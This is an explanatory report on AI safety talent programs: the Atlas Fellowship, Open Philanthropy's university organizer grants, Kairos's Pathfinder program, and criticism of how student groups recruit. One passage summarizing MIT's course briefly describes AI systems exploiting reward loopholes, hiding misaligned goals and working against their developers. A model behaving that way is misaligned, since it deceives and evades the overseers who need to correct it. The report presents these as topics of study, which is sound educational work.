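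Defenders compared Atlas with the Thiel Fellowship, which gives young people $100,000 to pursue their own projects. One argued that if a few people do most of the good, it is worth paying an extra $45,000 to get someone exceptional instead of ten people who are very good. Another said that $50,000 gives a young adult the freedom to do research without taking a job to pay the rent. A reader asked why, if freedom was the point, Atlas limited the money to academic expenses. The junior counselor replied that most big scholarships pay only for tuition, while Atlas fellows could also spend theirs on research, tutors, small projects and travel to conferences. Nobody in the exchange had good evidence about how many applicants a smaller sum would have attracted.

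There was better evidence on whether the fellows needed the money. One fellow reported the results of a poll by Vollmer, in which seven respondents said their parents were already paying for everything, nine had a full scholarship from elsewhere, and 36 said that having their costs covered would help their careers or reduce their loans. So about 30 percent of these 52 students already had university paid for and could have gone without Atlas. The critic fairly objected that fellows had a reason to overstate their need if they thought Atlas might offer more money, but it would take a lot of exaggeration to reverse the result. One fellow from a family that could pay full tuition said the scholarship was still useful because it would support a gap year of possibly unpaid work abroad.

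The critic also asked about several rumors and later added claims that other people had sent in. The replies settled some of them:

| Claim | What came of it |
|---|---|
| Atlas spent $10,000 on a coffee table | Wrong. It cost about $2,200, and Lightcone, the organization behind LessWrong, later bought it from Atlas at list price |
| A founder did not believe in budgets | Unconfirmed. The critic had it from a contractor |
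| Atlas kept no list of its equipment, so thefts could go unnoticed | Unconfirmed. One commenter had seen reasonably stocked storerooms, which does not settle the matter |
| Atlas removed a founder from its website because of the post | Probably wrong. A fellow said that Atlas had told fellows of the founder's departure in mid-December |
| One fellow held an Open Philanthropy undergraduate scholarship against its rules | Another fellow called this false, citing the forum's moderators, who had removed the links |
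| Atlas paid for a LessWrong workshop | Apparently true. The critic found Atlas credited as the funder in the workshop's announcement |
| Someone who had never applied to Atlas was told to claim expenses as a "Fellow" | The critic had a screenshot, but the replies did not settle it |

The workshop matters more than the furniture because it suggests that Atlas spent some of its money on people other than the students it had promised to support. That would not necessarily break the terms of a grant. Open Philanthropy gave the first $5 million for a summer program and scholarships, but the $1.8 million it gave in December 2022 was for general support, which a grantee can usually spend more freely. Whether Atlas broke any terms would also depend on what it had told its funders. The critic asked about this but got no answer.

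The critic also raised a rumor of a personal connection between the Open Philanthropy employee who had investigated the first grant and one of the founders. Open Philanthropy's communications officer replied that the investigator had followed its policy on disclosing relationships, and that decision-makers had reviewed the disclosure and allowed the investigator to continue. So there was something to disclose, and Open Philanthropy knew about it before making the grant. Outsiders cannot tell how much weight decision-makers gave it. A commenter believed that the investigator had since handed Atlas over to a colleague.

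Several readers thought the critic had treated people unfairly by publishing rumors, especially about their private lives. Others thought Atlas's leaders should have answered quickly themselves, since correcting the story about the table would have taken only a few minutes.

### Recruitment and what parents knew

The argument about recruitment applies to SPARC and ESPR as much as to Atlas. In 2018, Open Philanthropy repeated that it was especially interested in SPARC making students more aware of effective altruism, and in 2022 it thought the camp could encourage them to pursue ideas related to longtermism. These are unusual aims for a funder of mathematics camps for minors. The organizers of both camps have debated how much to teach explicitly about effective altruism, and have mostly decided on fairly little.

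A parent would have had trouble learning any of this from ESPR's description of itself, quoted in the EA Forum's entry on the camp, as a workshop for mathematically talented students who want to understand themselves and the world. Open Philanthropy published its reasons on its own website, but parents would have had to know who the funder was and then look up the grant, which few would have had reason to do.

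Atlas was more open. In April 2023 its organizers announced a second year in another post, *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*. They said that rationality and effective altruism had inspired them, and that their staff cared about risks from advanced AI, future pandemics and geopolitical instability. In response to the worry about indoctrination, they said that Atlas did not select students for their values or try to change their career plans, and that it chose instructors whom it trusted to help students clarify their own values.

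Some features of the program support that answer. The core classes covered reasoning, markets, mathematical modeling and integrity, while AI risk was an elective, as were climate change and ending poverty. In 2022, applicants had to analyze an essay on AI risk and come up with a counterargument, so Atlas did not simply reward agreement. According to the junior counselor, fellows could get the scholarship before attending, so they could have ignored the curriculum and kept the money.

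However, applicants may have felt pressure to agree even if Atlas did not intend it. One finalist wrote that applicants had to fit their answers to how Atlas's staff thought, and that students from elite schools were better at this. A 15-year-old competing for $50,000 has a reason to guess what the judges believe. The junior counselor saw this incentive as an advantage because it made applicants read the argument about AI carefully, but a parent might reasonably see it as a problem.

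### The second year and the closure

For 2023, Atlas cut the scholarship to $10,000, which lowered the most it could pay 100 fellows from $5 million to $1 million. It also reduced the number of finalists, who got $1,000 each, from 500 to at most 100. Open Philanthropy's last grant, of $2 million, came in the same month as the announcement, according to Good Ventures' *Atlas Fellowship* (2023). The cut made it possible to test the critic's guess. If the 2023 applicants were about as strong as the first year's, Atlas had probably paid too much in 2022, although the program was also better known by 2023, which could have helped it attract strong applicants.

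Atlas scheduled two summer sessions with a special focus on AI, and planned two more for November and December if it got enough strong applications. Instead, it announced in November that it would run no more programs. Vollmer gave three reasons in Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023):

- He had hoped to expand to hundreds of students a year, but the funding landscape had changed and probably would not support this.
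- The program had helped exceptional young people take on ambitious projects, but less than he had initially hoped.
- AI was advancing rapidly, and he and other staff members expected to do more good by working on its safety themselves.

The first reason is plausible because one of Atlas's two original funders had collapsed a year earlier and the other had raised its standard for grants. The third reverses the multiplier argument, since people who had been bringing others into the field decided that their own work was now worth more. Bergal conceded that time is the weak point of any program for this age group. Someone who was 16 in the summer of 2022 would normally finish a bachelor's degree in about 2028. People who expected slower AI progress would have had less reason to close Atlas on these grounds.

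### What became of the students

The best data on results come from Atlas's own anonymous surveys, which more than 80 percent of the 2022 fellows answered. Fellows rated the program 9 out of 10, both immediately afterward and several months later. The median fellow also reported using reasoning techniques, such as adjusting their confidence in light of evidence, about once a week instead of once a month. The surveys do not show whether fellows' plans changed, and Atlas did not compare fellows with the hundreds of finalists it rejected.

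The organizers thought the experience had been fairly transformative for about 30 percent of the fellows. Some had learned much more about machine learning or AI safety, some had gained the confidence to build things, and some had made lasting friends. One fellow helped develop a proposal for an international agency to verify AI agreements, as part of a report for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction.

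Atlas cost $77,000 per fellow, so if it transformed 30 percent of them, it spent about $257,000 per student transformed, and only some of those students turned to AI safety. At its 2017 cost, ESPR would match that figure if it transformed one student in 60. It may well have done better, but nobody appears to have published a count of what ESPR's or SPARC's alumni went on to do. Respondents to Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey mentioned the programs too rarely to fill that gap.

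Many Atlas fellows had not used any of their scholarship money by early 2023, since it did not expire. Atlas paid them another $688,100 in 2024, after the program had closed, so at least some of the 2022 fellows were probably still students then.

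## University groups: paying student organizers, and the handover to Kairos

An AI safety university group is a student club that introduces other students to the risks of advanced AI and helps the most interested find work on the problem. People most often named university groups when Open Philanthropy asked them in 2023 what had shaped their careers. The groups also reach more people than the summer programs did. Georgia Tech's group alone accepted more students in 2025–26 than Atlas did in its first year. Open Philanthropy made small grants to organizers at more than a hundred universities and much larger ones for the groups at Harvard and MIT.

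### What a group does in a term

At MIT, the term starts with an eight-week reading group, which is how most members join. According to MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved* (2026), sections of about ten people meet once a week in the group's office with two experienced members, and the group provides dinner. Participants have no work between meetings. Harvard's group, the AI Safety Student Team (AISST), works similarly. AISST told applicants in *Summer AI Safety Intro Fellowships in Boston and Online* (2025) that in-person meetings would last two hours and that they would do the reading during the session.

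The spring 2026 curriculum of MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* begins with how fast AI is advancing, then covers how training can go wrong. Developers may reward the wrong thing, so that a system learns to exploit a loophole ("outer alignment"). Or a system may learn a different goal from the one its developers intended, and perhaps hide it ("inner alignment"). Later topics include getting useful work from a system that may be working against its developers, studying what happens inside a model, and American export controls on chips. The course ends with careers in AI safety. Harvard also runs a policy reading group, which both groups advertise.

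Students who finish can apply for membership, and the application takes about an hour. MIT's group also accepts independent researchers and students from other Boston universities. Members can use the office at any hour and get computing power for research. They discuss new papers every week, meet visiting researchers, and can take technical training based on the ARENA bootcamp. Every semester the two groups hold a joint weekend retreat, where students meet professors and people who work in the field. Students at past retreats have built small language models from scratch and replicated published papers.

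The Harvard group started in the spring of 2022. Its founder wrote in *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team* that it aimed to encourage undergraduates to pursue careers in technical AI safety and had more than 15 active members after three months. The Harvard Crimson reported in March 2023 that it had grown to 35 Harvard and MIT students, with roughly 50 others in its reading groups. In *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, the organizers attributed part of their early success to outreach that emphasized the technically interesting parts of the problem more than its moral importance.

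### From the reading group to a job

Adam Kaufman's account in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* follows this sequence closely. He had long thought that a superintelligent machine would be frightening, but did not expect anyone to build one in his lifetime. When he arrived at Harvard he joined the reading group, where he made most of his close friends, and he grew more worried as language models improved. He had the hot-tub conversation with Buck Shlegeris at one of the group's retreats. He then applied to MATS, spent the program at Redwood, and took time off from his degree to keep working there. Kaufman doubts he would have seriously considered this work without friends who were planning to do it.

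Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI, benefited from older students who kept pushing him to apply for things. In his first year Harvard had no formal AI safety group, only seven to ten people who met weekly in a dining hall to talk about existential risk. He went to a long workshop in California and then to REMIX, a Redwood bootcamp on how models work internally. He said the older students' encouragement made him much more likely to do the bootcamp. After they graduated, he took over as the group's director.

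Bergal acknowledges partly cherry-picking these accounts. A third, from Max Nadeau, who now makes technical AI safety grants at Coefficient Giving, also involves Harvard. All three men describe help they received at particular moments, which is better evidence than a name ticked on a survey list. But like the surveys, the essay leaves out students who attended for eight weeks and then went into unrelated careers such as banking.

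### The University Organizer Fellowship

Before 2022 the Centre for Effective Altruism funded student organizers. In summer 2022 Open Philanthropy launched the University Organizer Fellowship, which paid organizers for their time and covered their groups' costs. It was open to students and non-students at any college or university in the world. At first the groups could be about effective altruism, existential risk, rationality or particular causes. Open Philanthropy later described the scope as preventing global catastrophic risks and listed AI, biosecurity, effective altruism and forecasting.

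Open Philanthropy first set pay as an annual salary range, which it reduced in proportion for part-time work, and later switched to hourly rates for part-time organizers:

| Part-time organizer | Earlier full-time equivalent, per year | Later rate, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate, US | $45,000–80,000 | $21–27 |
| Other, US | $60,000–95,000 | $25–32 |
| Undergraduate, UK | £31,800–47,800 | £15–19 |
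| Other, UK | £35,800–55,900 | £18–23 |

Assuming a 2,000-hour working year, the earlier range for American undergraduates works out to $22.50 to $40 an hour, so the minimum barely changed while the maximum fell by about a third. At the later rates, an undergraduate who organized for ten hours a week over a 15-week semester would have earned $3,150 to $4,050. Most grants went to people working 15 hours a week or less. The few full-time organizers in the US later got at least $5,500 to $7,000 a month, plus $10,000 a year for health insurance.

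Open Philanthropy usually paid the whole amount up front as a personal grant, and organizers were not its employees. They could spend up to a tenth of their paid time learning about their group's subject, for example by reading machine learning papers. Groups could also get money for food, supplies and retreats, commonly $2,000 to $40,000 a year.

Applicants had to say how many hours they would work, what they would do and what relevant experience they had. Open Philanthropy told them that they did not need to have organized before, and that previous organizing was generally not the main factor in its decision. References were optional. Applicants who passed an initial screen might have to answer more questions in writing or on video, or do an interview. Open Philanthropy aimed to decide within six weeks. Its application form asked applicants to agree to read the Centre for Effective Altruism's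 advice on members' wellbeing, and further advice if they planned an overnight event.

Open Philanthropy's *University Organizer Fellowship* (2025) gives a total of $6,798,374 for grants made from 2022 to 2024. It lists more than 100 universities, from Stanford and Oxford to Lupane State University in Zimbabwe, so the average was less than $70,000 per university over the whole period. Open Philanthropy did not say how much went to AI safety groups and how much to effective altruism groups.

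### Offices and operating costs at Harvard and MIT

The groups at Harvard and MIT got much more, through separate grants to the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, a nonprofit that supports them. Open Philanthropy paid for outreach and education, and then for an office lease for the Harvard group. The dates of the two later grants come from Good Ventures' pages for the Harvard team and for both student groups.

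| Purpose | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety outreach and education, including both groups | probably February 2023 | $387,741 |
| Office lease for the Harvard group | probably March 2023 | $151,678 |
| Education and outreach at Harvard | November 2023 | $550,000 |
| Operating costs of both groups | October 2024 | $1,170,000 |

These grants total about $2.26 million, a third of what the fellowship spent at all its universities, although the first grant also covered work outside the two groups. The office, dinners and well-staffed reading groups at Harvard and MIT are therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary student group could afford. An organizer elsewhere with $5,000 for the year could perhaps pay for a weekly dinner for one section and little else.

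The same nonprofit received $78,000 for a multi-day workshop for organizers of AI groups. In May 2025, Good Ventures recorded another $350,000 for the nonprofit's summer research fellowship, which would take up to 15 people. At about $23,000 a place, the fellowship was a more expensive next step for people who already knew they wanted to do research.

### Why Open Philanthropy gave the program away

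Open Philanthropy handed the funding of university groups to other organizations in two stages. In December 2024, Rose (2024) announced in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* that effective altruism groups would have to apply to the Centre for Effective Altruism from the new year, as they had before 2022. AI safety groups could still apply to Open Philanthropy, but it would stop paying undergraduates to organize groups of any kind.

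Rose said the program moved partly because small grants to student groups take a lot of attention and his team had other things to do. He also said the Centre knew more about what was happening on each campus because it already mentored organizers and held retreats for them. He thought Open Philanthropy had been an okay home for the program but was not set up to be an excellent one. Good Ventures also wanted to work in fewer areas, though Rose said it had not decided to stop funding these groups. He did not cite doubts about effective altruism groups, and he said his team's view of the value of student groups had not changed.

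Rose found the decision about pay harder. Open Philanthropy had surveyed organizers it funded, and on average they said stipends had made them more motivated and effective and had increased their hours. Some could not have organized at all without the money. But many also said other students saw the payments somewhat negatively, or that they avoided mentioning them. Other student groups rarely pay undergraduates for part-time organizing, and Rose did not want people whose ideas were already unconventional to have to defend their pay as well. Several readers criticized his reasoning.

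In January 2025 Rose corrected the announcement to say that graduate students could still get stipends, because paying them is less unusual and their time is generally worth more. Open Philanthropy kept the graduate rate at $25 to $32 an hour in the US. It now said groups typically requested $2,000 to $10,000 a year for expenses, though some larger groups needed more.

In July 2025, Open Philanthropy closed what remained of the program and passed most AI safety groups to Kairos, a nonprofit founded in mid-2024 to bring more people into AI safety. Open Philanthropy had previously lacked a clear candidate to take over these grants, but it now thought Kairos had a strong team and a substantial record of helping organizers. It also thought organizers did better with more active support than its own grantmakers could give. Kairos had been running the Fieldbuilder Support Program, a mentoring scheme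 of at least three weeks that had reached organizers at more than 35 universities. Open Philanthropy had helped fund this kind of work with a grant of $886,285 to Kairos for advising, workshops and mentoring.

Open Philanthropy went from choosing the organizers itself to regranting through Kairos, so the change did not give student groups a new source of money. An organizer rejected by Kairos could once have applied to Open Philanthropy instead, and now has fewer places to try.

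### How Pathfinder works

Kairos combined the mentoring scheme with the grants in a new program, the Pathfinder Fellowship. Organizers had previously dealt with one body for money and another for advice (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025, *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*). A new group starts with $500, and Kairos then funds it from a budget that its organizers draft with their mentor's help. Kairos asks for mentors who have usually run a university group for at least a year and can hold three weekly one-hour calls with their organizer (*Apply as a Mentor*).

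Kairos said that it would set roughly the same bar as Open Philanthropy, with slightly different criteria, and give groups similar amounts. Selected graduate students could still get stipends. Experienced organizers who do not need a mentor can apply at any time of year for a Pathfinder Support Grant, which provides only money. The grant can cover a group's general budget or one activity, such as a hackathon.

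The legal arrangement also changed. Most student groups are not legal entities and cannot easily hold a grant, so Open Philanthropy had paid money into organizers' bank accounts and left them to deal with the tax. Kairos uses the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) as a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that takes legal responsibility for money spent by groups without their own charity. Organizers get a payment card with a spending limit. They no longer have to treat money for group expenses, such as pizza for a meeting, as a personal grant, and BERI can see how it is spent.

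The Pathfinder application for autumn 2026 was supposed to take about an hour, including recording answers to two short questions. Kairos' *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!* set a deadline of July 28 and promised decisions by August 3. Kairos made most decisions without a call. Organizers had to apply individually, even if several came from the same group. Effective altruism groups cannot use Pathfinder; they still apply to the Centre for Effective Altruism for money and mentoring.

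### What the groups did in 2025–26

Pathfinder took 65 organizers at 51 universities in 11 countries in the fall of 2025, according to Kairos. By September 2026, it had more than 100 organizers per semester, and Kairos wrote in a job advertisement, *Head of Groups*, that the worldwide network had grown from a few dozen groups to nearly 100.

These counts say little about what happens inside a group, but the organizers at Georgia Tech published unusually full figures for the year. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative (2026) runs separate introductory courses on technical research and on policy:

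| Course | Applications | Accepted | Share still attending at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, fall | 150 | about 58 | about 50% for technical courses |
| Policy, fall | 94 | about 22 | about 85% for policy courses |
| Technical, spring | 88 | 68 | about 50% for technical courses |
| Policy, spring | 27 | 21 | about 85% for policy courses |

In total, the group accepted about 169 of 359 applicants, and roughly 100 were still attending at the end. Many had stopped doing the reading, so the organizers are considering having people read during the meetings, as Harvard and MIT do. The group also reported that more than 15 members had gone on to paid fellowships or full-time jobs since its last update, at places including MATS and METR. It called this an outlier year, so other groups should not expect the same.

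Almost everyone in the group who won a competitive fellowship had shown an early interest in AI safety. The organizers concluded that they should spend more time on a few promising people. The early interest also makes the group's effect harder to judge, because students with a strong early interest are the most likely to have found the field on their own. Still, some details suggest that the group made a difference. One student joined the team within about a week of having dinner with an organizer, later did a research fellowship and is now METR's chief of staff.

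The group was less successful at helping people after the introductory course. About 40 people joined its more demanding technical study groups, and only two still work with the group. Of six research projects for recent graduates of the course, the group expects two to produce something publishable. Most graduates were not yet good enough for MATS, and Georgia Tech had few professors working on AI safety who could supervise them.

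In September 2026, Kairos said it had found about 80 former participants in full-time jobs at organizations it considers central to AI safety. That is about 7 percent of the more than 1,200 people Kairos says it has trained, though many of those trained are recent participants or still students. An AI agent searched for what past participants were doing, and staff checked each match by hand. The count covers all of Kairos's programs, including SPAR, a part-time remote program that pairs people with research mentors and is much larger than Pathfinder. Kairos gave no separate number for Pathfinder.

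Kairos believes its programs were responsible for a large share of these careers. It bases this on surveys of participants before and after its programs, and on the fact that many of the 80 had taken part only in Kairos's programs on their way into AI safety. This is better evidence than a count of alumni, but there is no comparison group. Kairos could make one for SPAR from rejected applicants, since SPAR got 6,000 applications for its latest round and expected to accept well over 500. Kairos is also building a database of consenting participants and job applicants, which it hopes could eventually help track what programs achieve.

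Kairos now thinks its best people (for Pathfinder, roughly the top 30 percent) take about five to nine months to start doing useful work, compared with the one to three years it used to assume. It attributes the change mainly to people feeling more urgency, and says some are dropping out of university to start sooner. If the new estimate is right, it weakens the objection that students will arrive too late to matter.

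Funding is also growing. Coefficient Giving has committed $50 million to Kairos over two years, of which Kairos plans to spend $9.5 million supporting university groups. For 100 groups, that would be $47,500 per group per year, several times the typical expense request of early 2025. The average will fall if Kairos adds many groups, and some of the money may go to regional organizers, whom Kairos wants to hire to support several groups each. Its staff grew from three people to 12 between January and September 2026. One reader of its announcement warned that it was taking on too many new projects at once.

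Pathfinder can only help organizers who come forward. In summer 2026, two founders of student groups started the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, with funding from Kairos, to look for students who could found groups elsewhere. They found that only 37 of the top 100 American universities had an AI safety group. Their priorities include Duke, Pennsylvania, Vanderbilt and Williams, although Open Philanthropy's fellowship had supported organizers at all four between 2022 and 2024. Some of that money probably went to effective altruism groups, and some AI safety groups may have closed when their founders graduated.

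## Complaints about recruitment in university groups

Several people who joined, ran or avoided university groups have published complaints about how the groups recruit. Most of the complaints concern effective altruism groups, through which many students came to AI safety before separate groups became common. *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* (Hawking, 2022) explains why its author and several friends stayed out of the movement. The post received 595 points and 132 comments, according to EA Forum's *Criticism of the effective altruism community*. Banerjee wrote *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023) after resigning as president of Columbia's effective altruism group. In July 2023 the Washington Post reported on AI safety recruitment at Stanford in an article that also ran in the Anchorage Daily News as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023).

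Hawking's post came out in May 2022, just before Open Philanthropy launched its own fellowship for student organizers, so it describes groups from when the Centre for Effective Altruism was funding organizers. Banerjee and the Post describe the fellowship's first year.

### Counting highly engaged members

Hawking mainly objected to how the movement measured success. The Centre wanted student groups to produce "highly engaged" members. Hawking thought organizers who tried to produce as many as possible would spend their time on people who agreed quickly and lose the ones who argued. Nobody would notice the loss, because people who leave after one talk rarely explain why.

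In *Is this indicative of your wider plans?*, the Centre's Campus Specialist team set a benchmark that each staff member who built up groups at priority universities should help at least eight people a year become highly engaged. Such people had to understand the movement's principles, reason well and take significant steps based on those principles, such as making a career plan. Agreement alone would not count. But a new career plan is much easier to see than good reasoning, so the benchmark could still favor quick converts.

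Hawking illustrated the problem with two imaginary students. Alice has heard many strange ideas and disputes the assumptions in the first session. Bob feels aimless, wants someone to tell him what to do, and finds the arguments thrilling. An organizer who needs eight recruits by the end of the year has a reason to spend more time with Bob. One reader replied that it is just as easy to imagine a skeptic who joins and an aimless student who leaves for another club. That is true, but one of Hawking's friends had roughly Alice's experience. The organizers of the friend's introductory course thanked him for his criticism, gave no satisfying answer, and built the following sessions on the claim he had disputed.

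James, of the Global Challenges Project, which runs workshops for students, agreed that groups neglect people like Alice but doubted that the metric was the cause. He had not seen group leaders trying hard to meet it. He said most had only a few hours a week and found it easier to talk to people who already agreed. If he is right, dropping the metric would change little, and the groups would need more help instead.

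Banerjee's account a year later suggests that organizers could feel pressure to recruit even without a target. He hosted a retreat for students from Columbia, Cornell, New York University and the University of Pennsylvania who were new to effective altruism. He thought it went well socially, but he felt he had failed because he had not convinced any of them to take the movement seriously, even though he knew that wasn't supposed to be the goal.

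The Centre set the benchmark for its own specialists. Open Philanthropy was a major funder of the Centre, but none of these critics describes Open Philanthropy setting a recruitment number. Open Philanthropy's form for student organizers had questions about their hours, plans and experience. The Centre later set a similar target for a few pilot universities. *Updates on CEA's Pilot University Program* describes a goal of eight or more highly engaged members graduating from each university every year by 2027.

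### Courses that lead to AI

Banerjee accused introductory courses of steering students to a conclusion. In a description he admitted was exaggerated, Columbia's course began with effective charities and animal welfare, moved on to the end of the world and the importance of future people, and reached AI in the sixth week. Participants who liked the early weeks but doubted the later ones could conclude that the movement had no place for them, which would leave the group increasingly made up of people worried about AI.

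His best evidence comes from a course he led. In the last week, he asked the five participants which problem was most pressing. Two said AI safety, two said global health and one said climate change. He urged the two who said AI safety to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, and did not follow up with the other three. If only those two had gone on to the next class, everyone in it would have put AI safety first, up from two-fifths, without anybody changing their mind.

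Banerjee also thought it a bad sign that students with no background in AI had chosen AI safety. Readers objected, with some justification, that two out of five is weak evidence of groupthink, and that people without training in climate science can reasonably worry most about the climate. Neither objection affects his admission about whom he followed up. He suspected that he had overestimated the influence of course leaders, because the people who became most involved often already held similar views.

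Two other organizers responded with accounts of their own:

- One had helped restart a group at another university and described an almost identical experience. Nearly all the regular members focused on AI safety, and the organizer left because others would not engage with criticism of it.
- The other ran a group at the University of Waterloo in Canada and had seen none of what Banerjee described. The group supported student projects, such as a cheap air purifier and a site giving advice on donations. The organizer suggested that only Columbia's group needed fixing.

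The Waterloo group's experience is compatible with Banerjee's, because the group ran no introductory courses and paid nobody, and he blamed courses and payments most. Three accounts are too few to show how common the problem was, since Open Philanthropy alone paid organizers at more than 100 universities.

Responsibility for the steering seems to be divided. Another commenter noted that the Centre's guides tell discussion leaders to guide the conversation and not to argue for one view. If leaders sometimes lectured participants in defense of effective altruism, as Banerjee said, they were ignoring this advice. But organizers took the order of topics from a widely shared syllabus.

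### Friendship and persuasion

When Hawking arrived at university, the local effective altruism group was inviting students to book a walk with a committee member, who would talk about the movement and give career advice. Hawking had known about effective altruism for years but found the invitation off-putting and was reminded of student religious groups. Hawking asked around and heard that the group wanted to trick people into signing away their future income. This was false, but the fact that people would say it was enough to keep Hawking away.

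Hawking also described more troubling practices. Organizers introduced the movement from prepared scripts and recorded details of private conversations, without asking, in the kind of software businesses use to track customers. One organizer admitted that if a series of moves would turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" play them. Hawking named no groups, so nobody can check the incidents, but people who replied treated the record-keeping as familiar. One commenter defended it on condition that organizers ask first and delete the information on request.

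The complaint that groups offered friendship in return for agreement started as a warning from Hawking, who did not object to free pizza at discussions but feared that students would call AI safety important if that earned them respect and friends. Banerjee says this happened to him. Three months after he joined, he attended a conference in San Francisco and then a retreat for organizers, where almost everyone he spoke to told him that AI safety mattered most. He knew little about the subject, so he nodded, and he went home convinced. At later events, people rewarded him for holding this view and expected him to justify any doubts.

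Several commenters remembered the opposite. They said senior people in the San Francisco Bay Area had pressed them to explain why they worried about AI, and had not taken them seriously when they agreed for poor reasons. One of them suggested that the accounts could both be true if careless agreement earns approval mainly from students and group leaders. If so, this complaint is mostly about how local groups behave.

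Banerjee thought retreats were especially risky because participants hear confident claims for days and have no time to check them. Jessica McCurdy, who led the Centre's university groups team, disagreed, saying retreats give people rare time to think about large questions and meet others who have acted on their answers. But she recommended that participants have another community to return to, and apologized for Banerjee's experience at one of the Centre's events. A commenter who had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality, the workshop organization that once sponsored SPARC, said its workshops had deliberately used an intense atmosphere to make people open to new ways of thinking, but never to promote a cause. The commenter became much less favorable to the university programs after learning that student retreats used such an atmosphere to promote one.

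Complaints about friendship in the groups are hard to assess because supporters, such as the Redwood researcher Adam Kaufman, credit the groups for it. A fairer test is whether people who change their minds can keep their friends. Banerjee planned to keep spending time with Columbia's organizers. The organizer who described an almost identical experience had also enjoyed everyone's company but had become almost entirely estranged from the group.

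### Free travel, food and pay

Critics also said that groups spent so much on students that it became harder to disagree. The Post reported a top rate of $80,000 a year for undergraduate leaders, along with $14,500 toward health insurance and a group budget of up to $100,000. It also reported free boba tea at Stanford and all-expenses-paid three-day workshops. Banerjee called his own pay "outrageous" but did not give the amount.

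The $80,000 was the top full-time rate. An American undergraduate working 15 hours a week, the most that a typical organizer worked, would have earned roughly $10,000 to $18,000 over 30 weeks of term. One commenter remembered a student wage of $9 to $10 an hour at Haverford College, or at most $4,500 for the same hours. The $80,000 figure was therefore misleading for most organizers, but their pay was still high by campus standards.

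The Post also reported that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on a pipeline of talent to fight rogue AI. That figure included funding for think tanks and research. Open Philanthropy's whole capacity-building program had given just over $350 million by the spring of 2024, so student recruitment can account for only part of the Post's total.

Nobody in these accounts lost money or a position for disagreeing. The organizer who had left the other group was sure that pretending to care most about AI safety would bring in money from the Centre, but never tried it. Banerjee said that the pay had not made him take his role more seriously. A commenter suggested that students who think promoting AI safety attracts funding may slowly come to believe in the cause, because people dislike arguing for things they doubt. This is plausible, but nobody offered evidence for it.

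There is much better evidence that the money put off outsiders. Someone who had been organizing in Cambridge since 2015 heard roughly ten groups of three people at a student fair call effective altruism a cult. People there also said that the free books, written by leading members, felt like doctrine. When another commenter was working for the London group in 2018, someone compared the books to free Bibles. (Boston's meetups lend books instead.) At Harvard, the student newspaper's Fifteen Minutes Magazine (2023) introduced a cover story on an effective altruism group by promising to explain why the students had so much money. Similar reactions to stipends were part of why Open Philanthropy stopped paying undergraduates.

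Open Philanthropy set the stipend rates, so this complaint concerns the funder more directly than the others do. *Quadratic Reciprocity's Shortform*, a series of brief pseudonymous forum posts, described strong incentives for young members to network, visit Berkeley and go to retreats, which took time away from learning and reflection.

### The focus on elite universities

The movement concentrated on a small number of prestigious universities. The Centre chose priority universities for its specialists, and Open Philanthropy spent far more on the groups at Harvard and MIT than on a typical group. Nobody disputes this concentration, but critics disagreed with the reasons for it.

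A data scientist in her thirties who was considering the movement told Hawking that the focus on young students seemed a bit predatory and that the constant mention of top institutions seemed elitist. She had a Berkeley degree but had grown up poor, and worried that people would judge her more by her education than her work. A reader in their fifties felt even more out of place.

One commenter defended the policy by arguing that students are still choosing careers and have time to read, and that a few campuses bring together talented people who will later work at many different companies. Another replied that an outsider might see the same facts as reasons for distrust, since young people are easier to influence and the policy gives more to those who already have a lot.

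The policy also fits the movement's stated needs poorly. Hawking cited a survey of its leaders in which AI expertise came sixth among the skills in short supply, behind policy knowledge, management, setting priorities, entrepreneurship and social skills. One reader thought groups would find at least four of the six more easily among working professionals. In a 2023 survey by Justen, Base and Li, of the Centre, AI safety experts most wanted information security specialists, followed by machine learning academics and promising doctoral students. Universities can supply the academics and doctoral students, but undergraduate clubs mostly reach people who are years from being either.

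Respondents to the funder's 2020 survey credited groups at a few famous universities, but this is weak support for the policy because a student at a university with no group could not have credited one.

### AI safety groups outside effective altruism

James wanted more groups for particular causes, such as animal welfare and AI alignment, alongside the general ones. The Cambridge organizer also felt more comfortable with groups focused on one problem, while still supporting the city's effective altruism group. In such groups, students could work on a problem without adopting a whole philosophy. A respondent to Banerjee argued that AI safety should have its own movement, partly to stop it from taking over effective altruism. Others worried that people who disagreed about which causes matter would talk to each other less.

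Justen and colleagues approached 54 AI safety experts, and 19 answered. A majority of the 19 wanted separate effective altruism and AI safety groups at the top 20 universities, but they were less certain about the top 100. A majority also thought that contact with effective altruism generally improved people's AI safety work, though some mentioned harm from its associations, including "cultiness". The experts were people the Centre's staff knew, so they were probably friendlier to effective altruism than the field as a whole.

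Separating AI safety groups from effective altruism groups answers part of the complaint about courses. A student who joins an AI safety group knows what its organizers care about, and won't come to discuss global poverty and find the conversation turning to AI. But the Post's reporting from Stanford shows that a separate group can recruit in much the same way. Gabriel Mukobi, who had come to AI safety through Stanford's effective altruism club, announced the Stanford AI Alignment group in the summer of 2022. His published plan, illustrated with a drawing of a tree, was to attract many students and "funnel" the most promising ones upward. When he advertised the group's seminar to Stanford's mailing lists that September, he mentioned neither effective altruism nor longtermism.

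Mukobi also wrote that, to protect its reputation, the group would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". Skeptical professors are some of the people best able to tell students where the arguments fail. The seminar carried course credit, and 100 students had completed the group's discussion programs when the Post published its article. The whole plan was public, so it is stronger evidence than an anonymous anecdote, although it describes the intentions of one group in its first months. Mukobi told the Post that he understood why some people found the movement cultish.

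Paul Edwards, who helped develop Stanford's course on preventing human extinction, worried that students learned from online forums where authors revised their work in response to comments. He found the writing readable but thought it bypassed expert review. By the summer of 2023, he expected a postdoctoral fellow to teach a regular course on alignment in the computer science department. Such a course could address his objection, though it would not give students the friends and career contacts that a club does.

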